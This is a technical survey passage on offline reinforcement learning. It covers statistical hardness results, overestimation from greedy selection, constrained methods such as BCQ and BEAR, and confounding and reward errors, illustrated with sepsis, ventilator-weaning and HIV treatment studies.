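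Liu and colleagues show that the data can be enough if they cover one good policy, as long as the algorithm ignores the estimated values of states and actions that are too rare in the data. The learned policy then performs about as well as the best policy that the data cover well, provided the function class is adequate for the modified updates and the user can estimate how common each state and action is. This would solve the problem of the two actions, but it would not help the hospital, where the data poorly cover the policy that works.

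### Covering the features but not the states

With linear features, one might hope that batch learning needs only the kind of data that ordinary regression needs. A regression with ten features can predict outputs for inputs it has not seen, provided its examples vary in all ten features and the true relationship is linear. A similar requirement on the data for batch learning would be much easier to meet, and a user could check it from the records.

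When the regression targets contain the values being estimated, the data can fail to determine those values even if the features can represent them exactly. Suppose state 1 earns nothing and leads to state 2, which earns the same unknown reward at every step forever. A single feature equals the discount factor γ in state 1 and 1 in state 2, so the right weight w gives both values exactly. If all the records come from state 1, the Bellman equation for each of them is γw = 0 + γw, which holds for every w, so no number of such records can determine the value of state 2. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) credit Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020) with discovering that two-state systems can be unlearnable in this way.

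Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved a related result for problems with a fixed number of steps. In these problems the records do determine the answer, but only if there are impossibly many of them. In one version, with eight features and ten steps, each step has four ordinary states and one special state. The data cover the ordinary states and both of their actions evenly, so they cover the features as well as any data could, but they never include a special state.

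The features make the special state worth twice as much as taking the first action in an ordinary state at the same step. That action earns nothing and leads to the next step's special state, so the values double with each step back from the end and grow by a factor of 1,024 over ten steps. In the ordinary states of the last step, the reward is either 1 or −1, and its average is either 0 or 1/1,024. A policy that starts in the first special state earns 0 if that average is 0, and 1 if it is 1/1,024.

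Telling these two averages apart takes roughly a million records from the last step. Each further step multiplies that number by four, so twenty steps require about a trillion. With d features and H steps, the required number grows like $(d/2)^H$. No algorithm can avoid this, because the earlier records are the same in both cases. Yet a single run of the policy in the real system would show which case holds. The same construction makes learning a policy hard if we add a first decision between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering this system.

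The features in this example can express the Q-function of every policy exactly, so the result rules out any general guarantee based only on realizability and coverage of the features. Wang, Foster and Kakade identify two conditions that avoid the problem. If the features are also Bellman complete, a moderate number of records is enough. Otherwise, the data must closely resemble what the new policy itself would visit. In their bound for this case, the mismatches at successive steps multiply, so a mismatch factor of 1.5 at each of twenty steps multiplies the bound on the squared error by more than 3,000.

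### When good coverage is not enough

The concentrability coefficient in that example is infinite because the special states never occur in the data. Dylan Foster (not Dean Foster, Kakade's co-author) and colleagues settled Chen and Jiang's conjecture with an example that is hard even though its coefficient is small.

Their example has only one real decision. One action leads to a known reward. The other leads to a random state from a hidden group within a very large set of intermediate states. From there, the process moves either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever or to one that gives no reward. The learner has to find out how often states in the hidden group lead to the rewarding state.

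The data make this hard because they include intermediate states outside the group, which no policy can reach. These states sometimes lead to another end state, whose reward never appears in the data. Foster and colleagues choose the numbers so that two different systems give the same overall frequencies.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
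| Chance that a member leads to the paying state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of records from intermediate states that lead to the paying state | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share that lead to the unreachable end state | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Better choice at the start | The known reward | The hidden group |

To distinguish the systems, the learner has to find records that share an intermediate state. For example, one record might show that the second action at the start led to a particular state, and another might show what followed that state. Such matches are rare when there are enough intermediate states. Foster and colleagues prove that the required number of records grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, even though C is at most 16 and there are only two candidate Q-functions, one of which is exactly right for every policy.

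They call the cause over-coverage. If the data contained only intermediate states that a policy can reach, the learner could get the answer from the share of records that lead to the rewarding state. A learner that could try the second action a few dozen times would also find the answer. But a learner that has only the fixed data, which mix reachable and unreachable states, cannot tell which records to discard.

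The problem remains even when the data come from actual policies, which cannot visit unreachable states. In a second, layered example, data from a mixture of policies overrepresent states that are reachable but unlikely. The number of records needed must then grow either with a power of the number of states, or exponentially with C or the horizon 1/(1 − γ).

Several extra assumptions rule out these results. One is Bellman completeness, but in the first example a complete class would need a separate function for each possible hidden group, and the number of groups is exponential in the number of states. Another is stronger coverage, where the data include every state that could follow any state and action, even an unreachable one, which would reveal the missing reward. A third is that actions have fixed outcomes, which lets the learner minimise the Bellman error without the distortion that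 chance introduces. Foster and colleagues left open whether records of complete episodes, instead of separate transitions, would also help.

### Distribution shift in practice

These systems are designed to be as difficult as possible, so real problems may not resemble them. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, tested this on six standard simulated tasks by evaluating fixed policies with fitted Q-iteration. They used features from neural networks already trained on the same task, which should be the features most likely to prevent errors from growing.

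An experiment on Walker-2d, a simulated two-legged robot, started with a million transitions from the policy under evaluation and then added transitions from random behaviour. The more random data it added, the worse the value estimates became. Even after it had added two million random transitions, a third of the data still came from the policy itself. No state-action pair was therefore more than three times as common in the policy's own data as in the whole dataset, which is excellent coverage by the standard of the concentrability coefficient.

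The bound for fitted Q-iteration does not apply here, because it also needs nearly complete features. Whether errors grow depends on essentially the same matrix H as in the convergence condition of Wu and colleagues. The mixture of records affects this matrix, so adding random data can make errors grow instead of shrink. Wang and colleagues found that errors grew substantially across their tasks, whether the extra data came from random behaviour or from weaker policies, and even after they tuned the algorithm's settings. The method was stable only when the data differed very little from what the policy itself would produce.

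A user could fix the Walker-2d case by discarding the random records. But nobody has records from a new policy before deploying it, so the experiment was easier than the situation batch learning is meant for. Wang and colleagues also criticise the benchmarks on which other methods had looked successful. Researchers often tuned those methods by running the learned policies in the simulator, which someone limited to fixed data cannot do. Wang and colleagues conclude that batch learning needs much stronger conditions than ordinary prediction, not that it is impossible.

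### Long tasks and very large datasets

More data alone may not solve the problem. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested existing methods on difficult, previously unsolved tasks, using datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual. Many of the methods stopped improving well below the best possible performance. After further experiments, the paper concluded that the length of the horizon was the main cause.

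The bound for fitted Q-iteration may explain this. A thousand times as much data divides the first term by about 32 but leaves the second, $\sqrt{C\epsilon_F}/(1-\gamma)^2$, unchanged. At γ = 0.99, the second term is 10,000 times $\sqrt{C\epsilon_F}$, so it can be large even when the error $\epsilon_F$ is small. This explanation is tentative because the bound describes the worst case and the experiments covered many different methods.

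Performance improved considerably when the algorithms used a shorter horizon. A common way to shorten it is to add up several recorded rewards before using an estimated value. With ten rewards in each target, an error passes through fewer rounds of bootstrapping, and the discount on the estimate is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Using this discount in the bound reduces the factor of 10,000 to about 110.

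The disadvantage is that the recorded rewards also depend on what the behaviour policy did in those ten steps. The courier's fleet always drives a worn van instead of servicing it. In the world where servicing a worn van costs nothing extra, a van that becomes worn is worth 40 if the courier services it immediately. If the target includes the fleet's next quarter, the van's value is only 4 + 0.8 × 40 = 36, because the fleet drives it once more before the algorithm can choose an action. A ten-step target would be much further off for a policy that differs from the fleet's at every step.

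*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon can lose information that no algorithm can recover. It presents this as a complement to the 2025 results, since a shorter horizon may help on many tasks and still be unsafe on some. If a benefit or harm appears only after the shortened segment ends, and nothing recorded within the segment predicts it, the algorithm will rank the actions without accounting for it.

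## Why choosing the highest predicted value favours overestimated actions

An algorithm can pick a bad policy even when its function class is adequate and every action appears in the data. Suppose there is one state and one decision. The baseline always takes an action whose average reward is 1.0, and the data contain 1,000 records of that action and two records of each of twenty others. Each of these rare actions has an average reward of 0.8, and individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5.

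The average of two such rewards has a standard deviation of 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. If the noise is normal, the highest of the twenty averages has an expected value of about 1.46, and at least one of them exceeds the baseline's estimate 99.9 per cent of the time. An algorithm that picks the highest estimate will therefore almost always replace the baseline with an action that is 20 per cent worse, while predicting a gain of about 46 per cent.

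| Number of rare actions | Records of each | Average estimate of the best-looking one | Chance that at least one beats the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 29% |
| 5 | 2 | 1.21 | 81% |
| 20 | 2 | 1.46 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.10 | 89% |
| 20 | 50 | 0.93 | 5% |

Each estimate is unbiased, so someone who picked a rare action in advance and then looked at its two records would see 0.8 on average. The bias comes from choosing after looking, because the action with the highest estimate is usually one whose recorded outcomes happened to be unusually good. The bias grows with the number of actions. More records reduce it, and with 50 records of each rare action, the baseline has the highest estimate about 95 per cent of the time.

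### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, where people also estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect the chosen option to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

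The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler's article first reported. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the figures for three options whose true values are a fixed step apart. With a step of one standard error, the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 originally published. With a step of two, the best option is chosen 92 per cent of the time but the expected disappointment is still 0.21, so the predicted value can be too high even when the choice is right.

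Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected before seeing the data. Suppose past experience suggests that rare actions are worth 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between actions. An estimate of 1.46 from two records then shrinks to 0.85, which is too low to justify switching from the baseline. An estimate of 1.3 from 50 records shrinks only to 1.13, which would justify a switch. The result depends on the prior expectation, but here that could have been partly estimated from the data. The forty records of rare actions average about 0.8, with a standard error of 0.08, which is fairly good evidence that these actions are worse as a group.

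### What bootstrapping adds

Fitted Q-iteration also uses the chosen action's estimated value in the targets for earlier states. Suppose every action in the one-state example leads back to the same state, and the discount factor is 0.9. The predicted value is then 1.46/(1 − 0.9) = 14.6, while the baseline is worth 10 and the chosen policy 8. The percentage differences are unchanged, but the gap between predicted and true value has grown from 0.66 to 6.6.

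In the four-transition example, going from A leads to B, going from B earns 10 and ends the process, and staying in B earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a baseline that always goes is worth 9 from A. If the record of staying in B is missing and the regression assigns that action a value of 15, the greedy policy goes to B and stays there. Its predicted value at A is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, but its true value is 0.

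The Q-function still fits the three remaining records exactly. The value 13.5 is also within the possible range, since rewards of up to 10 allow values of up to 100 at this discount factor. The mistake is an extrapolation error, an error in the estimated value of a state-action pair that is rare or absent in the data.

If the regression had assigned a value of 5 instead, the estimate would also have been wrong, because staying once and then going is worth 9. But the greedy policy would have gone from B, and its predicted value at A would have been correct. Taking the maximum discards an estimate that is too low as long as a better action has an accurate one, but it selects an estimate that is too high and passes it back to earlier states.

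Overestimation does not change the policy if all the actions in a state are overestimated by the same amount. If the estimates for going and staying are both 5 too high, their order stays the same. But the predicted value is still too high, so a user who compares it with the baseline's measured return may conclude that the policy is better when it is not.

Bootstrapping can also make equal errors unequal. Suppose all four records are present and every estimate is 5 too high after some round. Going from B ends the process, so its next target is the reward of 10, with no error. The target for staying in B is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, so the greedy policy now stays. With all four records, later rounds remove this error.

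### Separate estimates for choosing and valuing

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, found that the deep Q-network substantially overestimated values in some Atari games. They adapted an earlier remedy, double Q-learning, which keeps two Q-functions. One picks the best-looking action, and the other supplies its value.

In the one-state example, we could use the first record of each rare action to choose an action and the second to estimate its value. Luck in the first record is independent of luck in the second, so the estimate for the chosen action averages 0.8 instead of 1.46. If this state follows another one, the inflated value no longer enters the earlier state's target. The new estimate is somewhat low, because the best action in the state is worth 1.0.

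The choice does not improve, since some rare action still has the highest first record. If the user switches only when the second record also beats the baseline, the chance of a wrong switch falls from 99.9 to 34 per cent. But this rule selects for high second records, which average 1.33 in the cases where the user switches, so the predicted value is again too high.

Double estimation works best when the two estimates have independent errors. Double DQN, the version van Hasselt and colleagues built for deep networks, chooses actions with the current network and values them with an older copy of it. The two networks are likely to share many errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy.

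Splitting the data does not help when an action has no records. In the four-transition example, both Q-functions would have to extrapolate the value of staying in B. If both are fitted with the same regression method to similar records, both may give a value of 15.

### Why trying the action corrects the error

A learner that acts while it learns would follow its greedy policy to B and stay there. This trial gives it the missing record, with a reward of 0 and B as the next state. The target for staying in B becomes 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 in the next round, then 12.15, 10.94 and 9.84. After four rounds, going from B looks best again, and the learner has wasted one step because of the error. If the results were random, it would need more trials, but because of the overestimate it would keep trying the action until the estimate fell.

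Acting greedily does not correct underestimates in this way, because the greedy policy avoids the actions it underestimates. An online learner therefore also takes some actions to explore, sometimes at random. A batch learner can neither test the actions it overestimates nor explore. It can run more rounds on the three records, but none of them contains the result of staying in B. The policy first tries staying in B after deployment, and then does so at every step.

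### A batch learner and the agent that supplied its data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, tested how much this difference matters. They used DDPG, a continuous-action algorithm that trains one network to estimate Q-values and another to choose actions with high estimates. One DDPG agent collected data in simulated robot tasks, and a second learned from those data without acting. The main task was Hopper, in which a one-legged robot has to hop forward.

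| Dataset | How the first agent produced it | What happened to the batch learner |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | A million steps of training, with a lot of random noise added to the actions | Performed worse than the first agent, with highly unstable value estimates |
| Concurrent | A million steps of training with less noise, while both agents learned from the same records | Performed much worse than the first agent in every trial |
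| Imitation | A million steps by an agent that had finished training | Soon chose actions the expert would not take, and its value estimates diverged |

The concurrent result is the most striking because both agents used the same algorithm and the same records, yet only the agent that acted had stable value estimates. The batch learner started with different weights, so it preferred different actions early on, and the records did not contain the outcomes of those actions.

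The expert's data contain few examples of bad actions, as do the records of careful doctors. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup point out that extrapolation errors need not be positive on average. Taking the maximum produces persistent overestimation by selecting the positive errors.

The problem also affects older methods that cannot diverge. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup give an example with two states and two actions, using the kernel method of Ormoneit and Sen. The best action differs between the states, and the data contain one record of the best action in each. Because each action appears only once, the method gives it the same value in both states. At a discount factor of 0.9, the two actions have values of 5.26 and 4.74, so the greedy policy takes the higher-valued action in both states, even though it earns nothing in the second. Both values are correct for the recorded state-action pairs,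 and the error comes entirely from applying them to the missing pairs.

### Restricting the choice to familiar actions

The remedy that Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed is batch-constrained deep Q-learning, or BCQ. It limits the choice to actions similar to those in the data:

1. Train a generative model to produce actions like the ones recorded in a given state.
2. Draw several candidate actions from this model.
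3. Adjust each candidate slightly, within a fixed limit, to raise its estimated value.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest Q-value, both when acting and when computing targets.

BCQ also trains two Q-networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate in the targets. This lowers the estimated value of states where the networks disagree, which tend to be unfamiliar. The method imitates the data if it considers only one candidate action and doesn't adjust it, and becomes ordinary Q-learning if it considers very many candidates and can adjust them without limit.

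BCQ matched or beat the agent that supplied the data on all three datasets and on a fourth, in which an expert took random actions 30 per cent of the time and added noise to the rest. Its value estimates were stable, although it sometimes failed on another robot task after small changes to its settings. Simple imitation did better than BCQ on the pure expert data. When Fujimoto, Meger and Precup allowed larger adjustments on those data, performance fell and the value estimates became less stable.

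In another experiment, a policy was trained to choose actions to which an ensemble of four or ten Q-networks gave similar values. The ensembles stabilised the values but did not keep the policy to the expert's actions, and the policy performed worse than BCQ. The networks can all give similar wrong values to an action that is missing from their training data.

BCQ needs a rule for deciding which actions have enough data to be considered. Excluding only unseen actions would remove none in the one-state example, because every action appears in the data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) describes a version for discrete actions that excludes any action less than 0.3 times as likely as the most common one in the same state. This removes all twenty rare actions, which have two records each against the baseline's 1,000. But it would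 also remove an action with 50 records and a true value of 1.5, even though those records would put its estimate about seven standard errors above the baseline. This happens because the rule compares how common the actions are, while 50 records can be enough to estimate an action's value however many records the others have.

### How the error accumulates

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe how an error grows from round to round. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the absolute error of the Q-value after round k, and $\delta_k(s,a)$ the part that the latest regression adds. Then

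$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right].$$

The bound for fitted Q-iteration comes from this accumulation of errors. The regression minimises its error only on recorded states and actions, so each round can add a large error elsewhere. If every round adds an error of 5 and γ is 0.9, the total can reach 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50.

This can happen in the four-transition example. Suppose the regression always places the missing action 5 above the estimate for going from A, instead of giving it a fixed value of 15. From the second round on, the value of staying in B rises through 14, 17.6, 20.8 and so on towards 50, while the value of going from A rises towards 45. The regression fits all three records exactly in every round.

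Kumar and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a standard algorithm on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. The policy's returns were negative, but its Q-values were enormous and positive, and more data did not solve the problem. Standard algorithms often did well on data from a policy that acted at random. Such a policy takes every action equally often, so no action is unfamiliar when the algorithm picks the one with the highest predicted value.

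BCQ did poorly on the random data. Kumar and colleagues argue that BCQ stays too close to the proportions in which the behaviour policy chose its actions. Their own method, BEAR, tries only to exclude actions that the behaviour policy almost never took, and the learned policy can choose freely among the rest. BEAR did well on random and expert data, and beat BCQ on data from partly trained policies, but its performance sometimes still declined in long runs.

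But accumulation may not be the main cause of failure. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of Double DQN agents on 57 Atari games. In each pair, one agent acted, and both made the same updates from its records in the same order. The passive agent, which did not act, generally failed to learn well. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than three quarters of the states on average.

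The passive agent strongly overestimated some values in about twelve of the games. When Ostrovski and colleagues computed its targets with the active agent's networks, the overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent performed only a little better. They conclude that bootstrapping makes the failure worse, but that poor generalisation to rarely recorded actions is a more fundamental cause. A network can predict reasonable values on average and still rank these actions wrongly.

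### The dispute over diverse data

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They recorded everything deep Q-networks did while learning 60 Atari games, about 50 million transitions per training run. They then trained new agents on these logs without constraining them to stay near the data. On their scale, a random player scores 0 per cent and the fully trained online agent 100 per cent.

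An offline copy of the original deep Q-network had a median score of 83 per cent and beat the online agent in 17 games. Using Adam, a different method of adjusting the network's weights, raised the median to 112 per cent and the number of games to 41. REM, the method proposed in the same study, trains on random mixtures of many Q-estimates, and it reached 124 per cent and won in 49 games. Plain batch learning can therefore produce a policy better than any in its data.

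Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues then tested REM and other standard algorithms on nine Atari games, using 10 million transitions from a single partly trained agent. That agent took random actions a fifth of the time in most episodes, so the data included some exploration. Even the best standard algorithm generally did worse than the noisy agent that produced the data. BCQ beat every other method in all nine games, but in most it only matched the same agent without its noise. The researchers describe BCQ's performance as closer to robust imitation than to true batch learning.

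The amount of data cannot fully explain the disagreement. Agarwal and colleagues trained REM on a random tenth of their logs, about 5 million transitions, which is half as much data as in the test where REM failed. REM still performed about as well as the online agent on most of the five games they tested, though its performance collapsed when they kept only one per cent of the logs. The two studies used different games and training times, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the variety of the data mattered a great deal.

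The logs of a learning agent contain the actions of many successive policies, from nearly random to skilled. When the agent overestimated an action, it tended to try it and record a result worse than predicted. A batch learner that later overestimates the same action can use this data to correct its estimate. A finished policy no longer makes most of these mistakes, so its logs lack the data needed to correct them.

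Agarwal and colleagues also point to the choice of algorithm. They repeated a version of the final-buffer experiment with TD3, a successor to DDPG designed to reduce overestimation. TD3 clearly beat the agent that had collected the data and did about as well as BCQ. But in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, TD3 did much worse than BEAR on data from a single partly trained policy, so a better algorithm seems to help most when the data are varied.

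In the Atari study, Agarwal and colleagues regularly tested the offline agents in the games and reported their best performance, an advantage that would not be available in practice. The agents began to get worse after a certain amount of training, so without those tests the scores might have been well below those reported.

Later work mostly supports the explanation based on variety in the data. Ostrovski and colleagues found that the passive agent did better, relative to the active one, when the active agent took more random actions. A larger store of past records mostly delayed the passive agent's decline. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022), Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues collected data by exploring without rewards, then added the rewards for a task afterwards. Unmodified algorithms trained on this data matched or beat those designed for batch learning. In *The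 Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021), a deep Q-network needed varied data even when the records were rich in rewards, but conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the data, did not.

*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reports a similar result for scheduling jobs on machines, where a batch learner found effective schedules by training on random ones. The paper attributes this partly to the fact that in scheduling, the rewards at each step add up exactly to the goal and every way of building a schedule takes the same number of steps. A computer can also try random schedules without harm, but a hospital cannot give patients random treatments to get better data. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues chose data from one policy because real systems usually run one policy for a fixed period.

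### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Overestimation still appears in recent tests. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) compared algorithms on a fixed dataset from a robot that plays games with people. Riedmiller's neural fitted Q-iteration severely overestimated the value of its policy, and its results varied widely between runs. The estimate from conservative Q-learning (CQL) was much closer to the reference value of −1.36.

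That reference is the average return in the records, so it measures the behaviour policy rather than the learned policies. If a learned policy were better than the behaviour policy, its true value would be above −1.36, and an accurate estimate of it would count as an error. The comparison is good evidence that neural fitted Q-iteration was unstable, but weaker evidence that CQL's estimates were accurate.

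*Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the Q-values for a simulated walking robot with the returns measured by running the learned policy in the simulator. The Q-values had a large error without the paper's correction, and the error shrank as the correction became stronger. Too strong a correction may make the Q-values underestimate good actions instead.

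## When the records misdescribe the system: hidden causes, change over time and rewards

Enough records of every action in every state would correct the overestimated values of rare actions, and a rich enough class of functions would remove fitting errors. The Q-function would then describe the process that produced the records, but only in terms of the recorded variables. A policy based on it could still fail for the following reasons.

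| Failure | What goes wrong | Example from a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Something unrecorded influences both the choice of action and the outcome | Doctors give a drug to patients who look ill, and nobody records how they look |
| Partial observation | The recorded state omits something that affects what happens next | The state omits earlier doses of a drug that works only once |
| Non-stationarity | The system is no longer the one that produced the records | Bacteria become resistant to the drug, or doctors work differently once they have the policy |
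| Reward error | The reward stands in badly for the aim | The reward counts normal blood pressure, but patients want to survive |

In *Clinical data based optimal STI strategies for HIV*, Ernst, Stan and colleagues (2006) expected most of these problems to arise with real patients. They applied fitted Q-iteration to records of 300 simulated people with HIV, choosing every five days which of two drugs to give. The learned strategy cycled the drugs for about 380 days and then stopped them permanently, leaving the simulated immune system in control of the virus. With real patients, tests could not distinguish healthy from infected cells of some types, responses would vary, and some people would skip doses. Researchers also could not use trial and error on real patients to find a suitable cost function. The simulation also left out the resistance to drugs that HIV develops over time.

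### A helpful treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Doctors judge severity at the bedside and treat 80 per cent of the severe cases but only 20 per cent of the mild ones. The treatment helps both groups.

| | Severe cases | Mild cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 240 of 400 survive (60%) | 95 of 100 survive (95%) | 335 of 500 survive (67%) |
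| Untreated | 40 of 100 survive (40%) | 360 of 400 survive (90%) | 400 of 500 survive (80%) |

Nobody recorded severity, so the learner has a single state and only the figures in the last column. With a reward of 1 for survival, the regression estimates a value of 0.67 for treatment and 0.80 for no treatment. The greedy policy therefore treats nobody, with a predicted survival rate of 80 per cent. The true rate would be 65 per cent, because only 40 per cent of the severe cases would survive. The doctors achieve a survival rate of 73.5 per cent, and treating everyone would achieve 77.5 per cent.

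The usual checks find nothing wrong. Each action has 500 records, so coverage is good, and the Q-function fits the averages exactly. A million more records from the same doctors would give the same values. A test on held-out records would also give the same values, because four in five untreated patients there would also be mild cases.

Fitted Q-iteration also passes the error back to earlier decisions. If the doctors could have sent these patients to another unit, where 78 per cent survive, the learned policy would keep them where they are, because the algorithm estimates that 80 per cent would survive there. In fact, fewer than 78 per cent would survive there whatever the doctors did.

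If the doctors had chosen treatment by coin toss, half of the patients in each row would have been severe cases. The records would then show 77.5 per cent survival with treatment and 65 per cent without it, and the recommendation would be right even though the records omitted severity. An unrecorded cause of the outcome confounds the records only if it also influenced the action.

### When the state leaves out history

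Choosing treatments at random does not help if the recorded state omits relevant history. Suppose a drug raises a patient's score by 6 the first time it is given but lowers it by 4 if it is repeated. In each of two hours, doctors toss a coin to decide whether to give the drug. The recorded state includes the hour but not whether the patient has already had a dose.

In the second hour, half of the recorded doses are repeats, so the average effect is (6 − 4)/2 = 1, and the greedy policy gives the drug in both hours. Without discounting, its predicted value is 6 + 1 = 7. But under this policy every second dose is a repeat, so the true value is 6 − 4 = 2, less than the value of 3.5 from deciding each dose by coin toss.

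The hospital could fix this by adding earlier doses to the state, since it has them on file. But sometimes the files lack the information. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) considers actions that nobody recorded. It used 500 stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, to compare three rules for giving intravenous treatment in sepsis, a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. A method that allows for hidden actions favoured always giving the treatment, and the paper suggests that allowing for them may change how policies compare.

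Dividing time into steps can also blur the order of events. If a four-hour step averages a patient's blood pressure from noon to four, and a nurse raises the drug dose at one, the average already includes the drug's effect. The record would show a high dose given to a patient with nearly normal pressure. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) cites two other 2026 papers on timing in clinical reinforcement learning, one on misalignment in sepsis data and one on resampling.

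### Systems that change

The courier's policy of servicing worn vans is worth 50 if a service is free apart from the lost quarter, compared with 40 for never servicing. If garages raise their prices after the fleet's records end, each extra 1 on the price lowers the policy's value by about 0.83, so it stops being an improvement once the price passes 12. The courier can calculate this threshold before switching and then monitor the price.

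Sometimes deploying the policy causes the change. If many couriers adopt it, the garage's queue may grow until a service takes four quarters instead of one. The policy would then be worth only 37.7, less than never servicing. The fleet's records could not have shown this, because nobody was following the policy when they were made. In a hospital, doctors who rely on software to tell them when to start a drug may examine patients less often. The policy would then have fewer and older measurements than it had in training.

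### Rewards that miss the aim

If the reward is wrong, a policy can leave its owner worse off even when its predicted value is exactly right. No held-out data would reveal the error, because the policy does earn the reward.

The weights in a reward can also hide a judgement that patients might not share. In the HIV study, five days on one of the drugs subtracts 20,000 × 0.7² = 9,800 points from the reward, and each extra HIV-specific immune cell per millilitre of blood adds 1,000. Ten such cells outweigh five days of the drug, and the learned strategy leads towards a state with about 353,000 of them. Side effects probably had little influence on that strategy, and a patient who suffers badly from them might want a different one.

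### Weaning patients from ventilators

Intensive-care doctors keep unusually detailed records, but they respond to many signs that no database contains. Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, used fitted Q-iteration to decide when to take patients off a ventilator and how heavily to sedate them. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back, while waiting too long raises the risk of pneumonia and delirium.

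The data came from MIMIC-III admissions with more than 24 hours of ventilation, 1,800 for training and 664 for testing. The state at each ten-minute step had 32 features, including vital signs, time on the ventilator and the number of earlier intubations, so it contained some history. The eight actions combined the ventilator being on or off with four levels of sedation. The reward favoured stable vital signs and successful removal of the tube, and penalised time on the ventilator and reintubation. Seven constants set the weights of these parts.

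To evaluate the policy, Prasad and colleagues sorted the test admissions by how often the hospital's actions had differed from the policy's. No patient needed reintubation when the actions matched completely, and the average number of reintubations generally rose as they differed more often. They concluded that the policy outperformed clinical practice on average.

The same comparison would make the harmful policy in the worked example look good, because 80 per cent of the patients whose care agreed with "never treat" survived, compared with 67 per cent of the others. Doctors may likewise have departed from the usual course for difficult patients, who may also have needed more reintubations. Prasad and colleagues mention muscle weakness that leaves a patient unable to protect the airway, which the charts may not show. They also point out that a successful removal shows only that the patient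 was ready by then, and that a fair evaluation would have to correct for the timing.

The researchers excluded patients who were not successfully discharged, including those who died, reasoning that better weaning would rarely have saved them. But if removing the tube early killed ten patients in a hundred and suited the other ninety, the exclusion would leave ninety successes and no failures in the data.

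The learned policy was also sensitive to the weights in the reward. In later work, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, looked for rewards that lead to policies that do not perform very differently from past practice and whose value can be estimated confidently from the records. This helps to exclude unreasonable policies, but quite different rewards could meet both conditions, and someone would still have to decide which one matches what patients need.

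### The AI Clinician

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers used 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour steps, and grouped patients' measurements into 750 states. They estimated the probabilities of moving between states under each of 25 dose combinations and rewarded 90-day survival. They then solved the resulting model by policy iteration, not by fitted Q-iteration or least-squares policy iteration.

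They then tested the policy on 79,073 admissions from other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to 100, its median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' policy. It would have given vasopressors 30 per cent of the time instead of 17 per cent, and less fluid on average. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations. Prasad and colleagues made the same kind of comparison.

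Jeter, Josef and colleagues built their own model from data on 5,366 patients and examined its advice for individual patients (*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, 2019). They pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs outscored the doctors' policy in most runs. They also questioned the four-hour time steps, the neglect of short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure, and the advice to give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure was normal.

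In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explained that the estimate for the no-drug policy uses only patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest patients. They argued that if the same bias had shaped the AI Clinician, it would mostly recommend no drugs, yet it recommends more vasopressors than the doctors gave. This answers one suspicion, but in making this argument they also conceded that their evaluation method can overrate a treatment because healthier patients received it. A similar bias could favour giving less fluid, which the AI Clinician also recommends.

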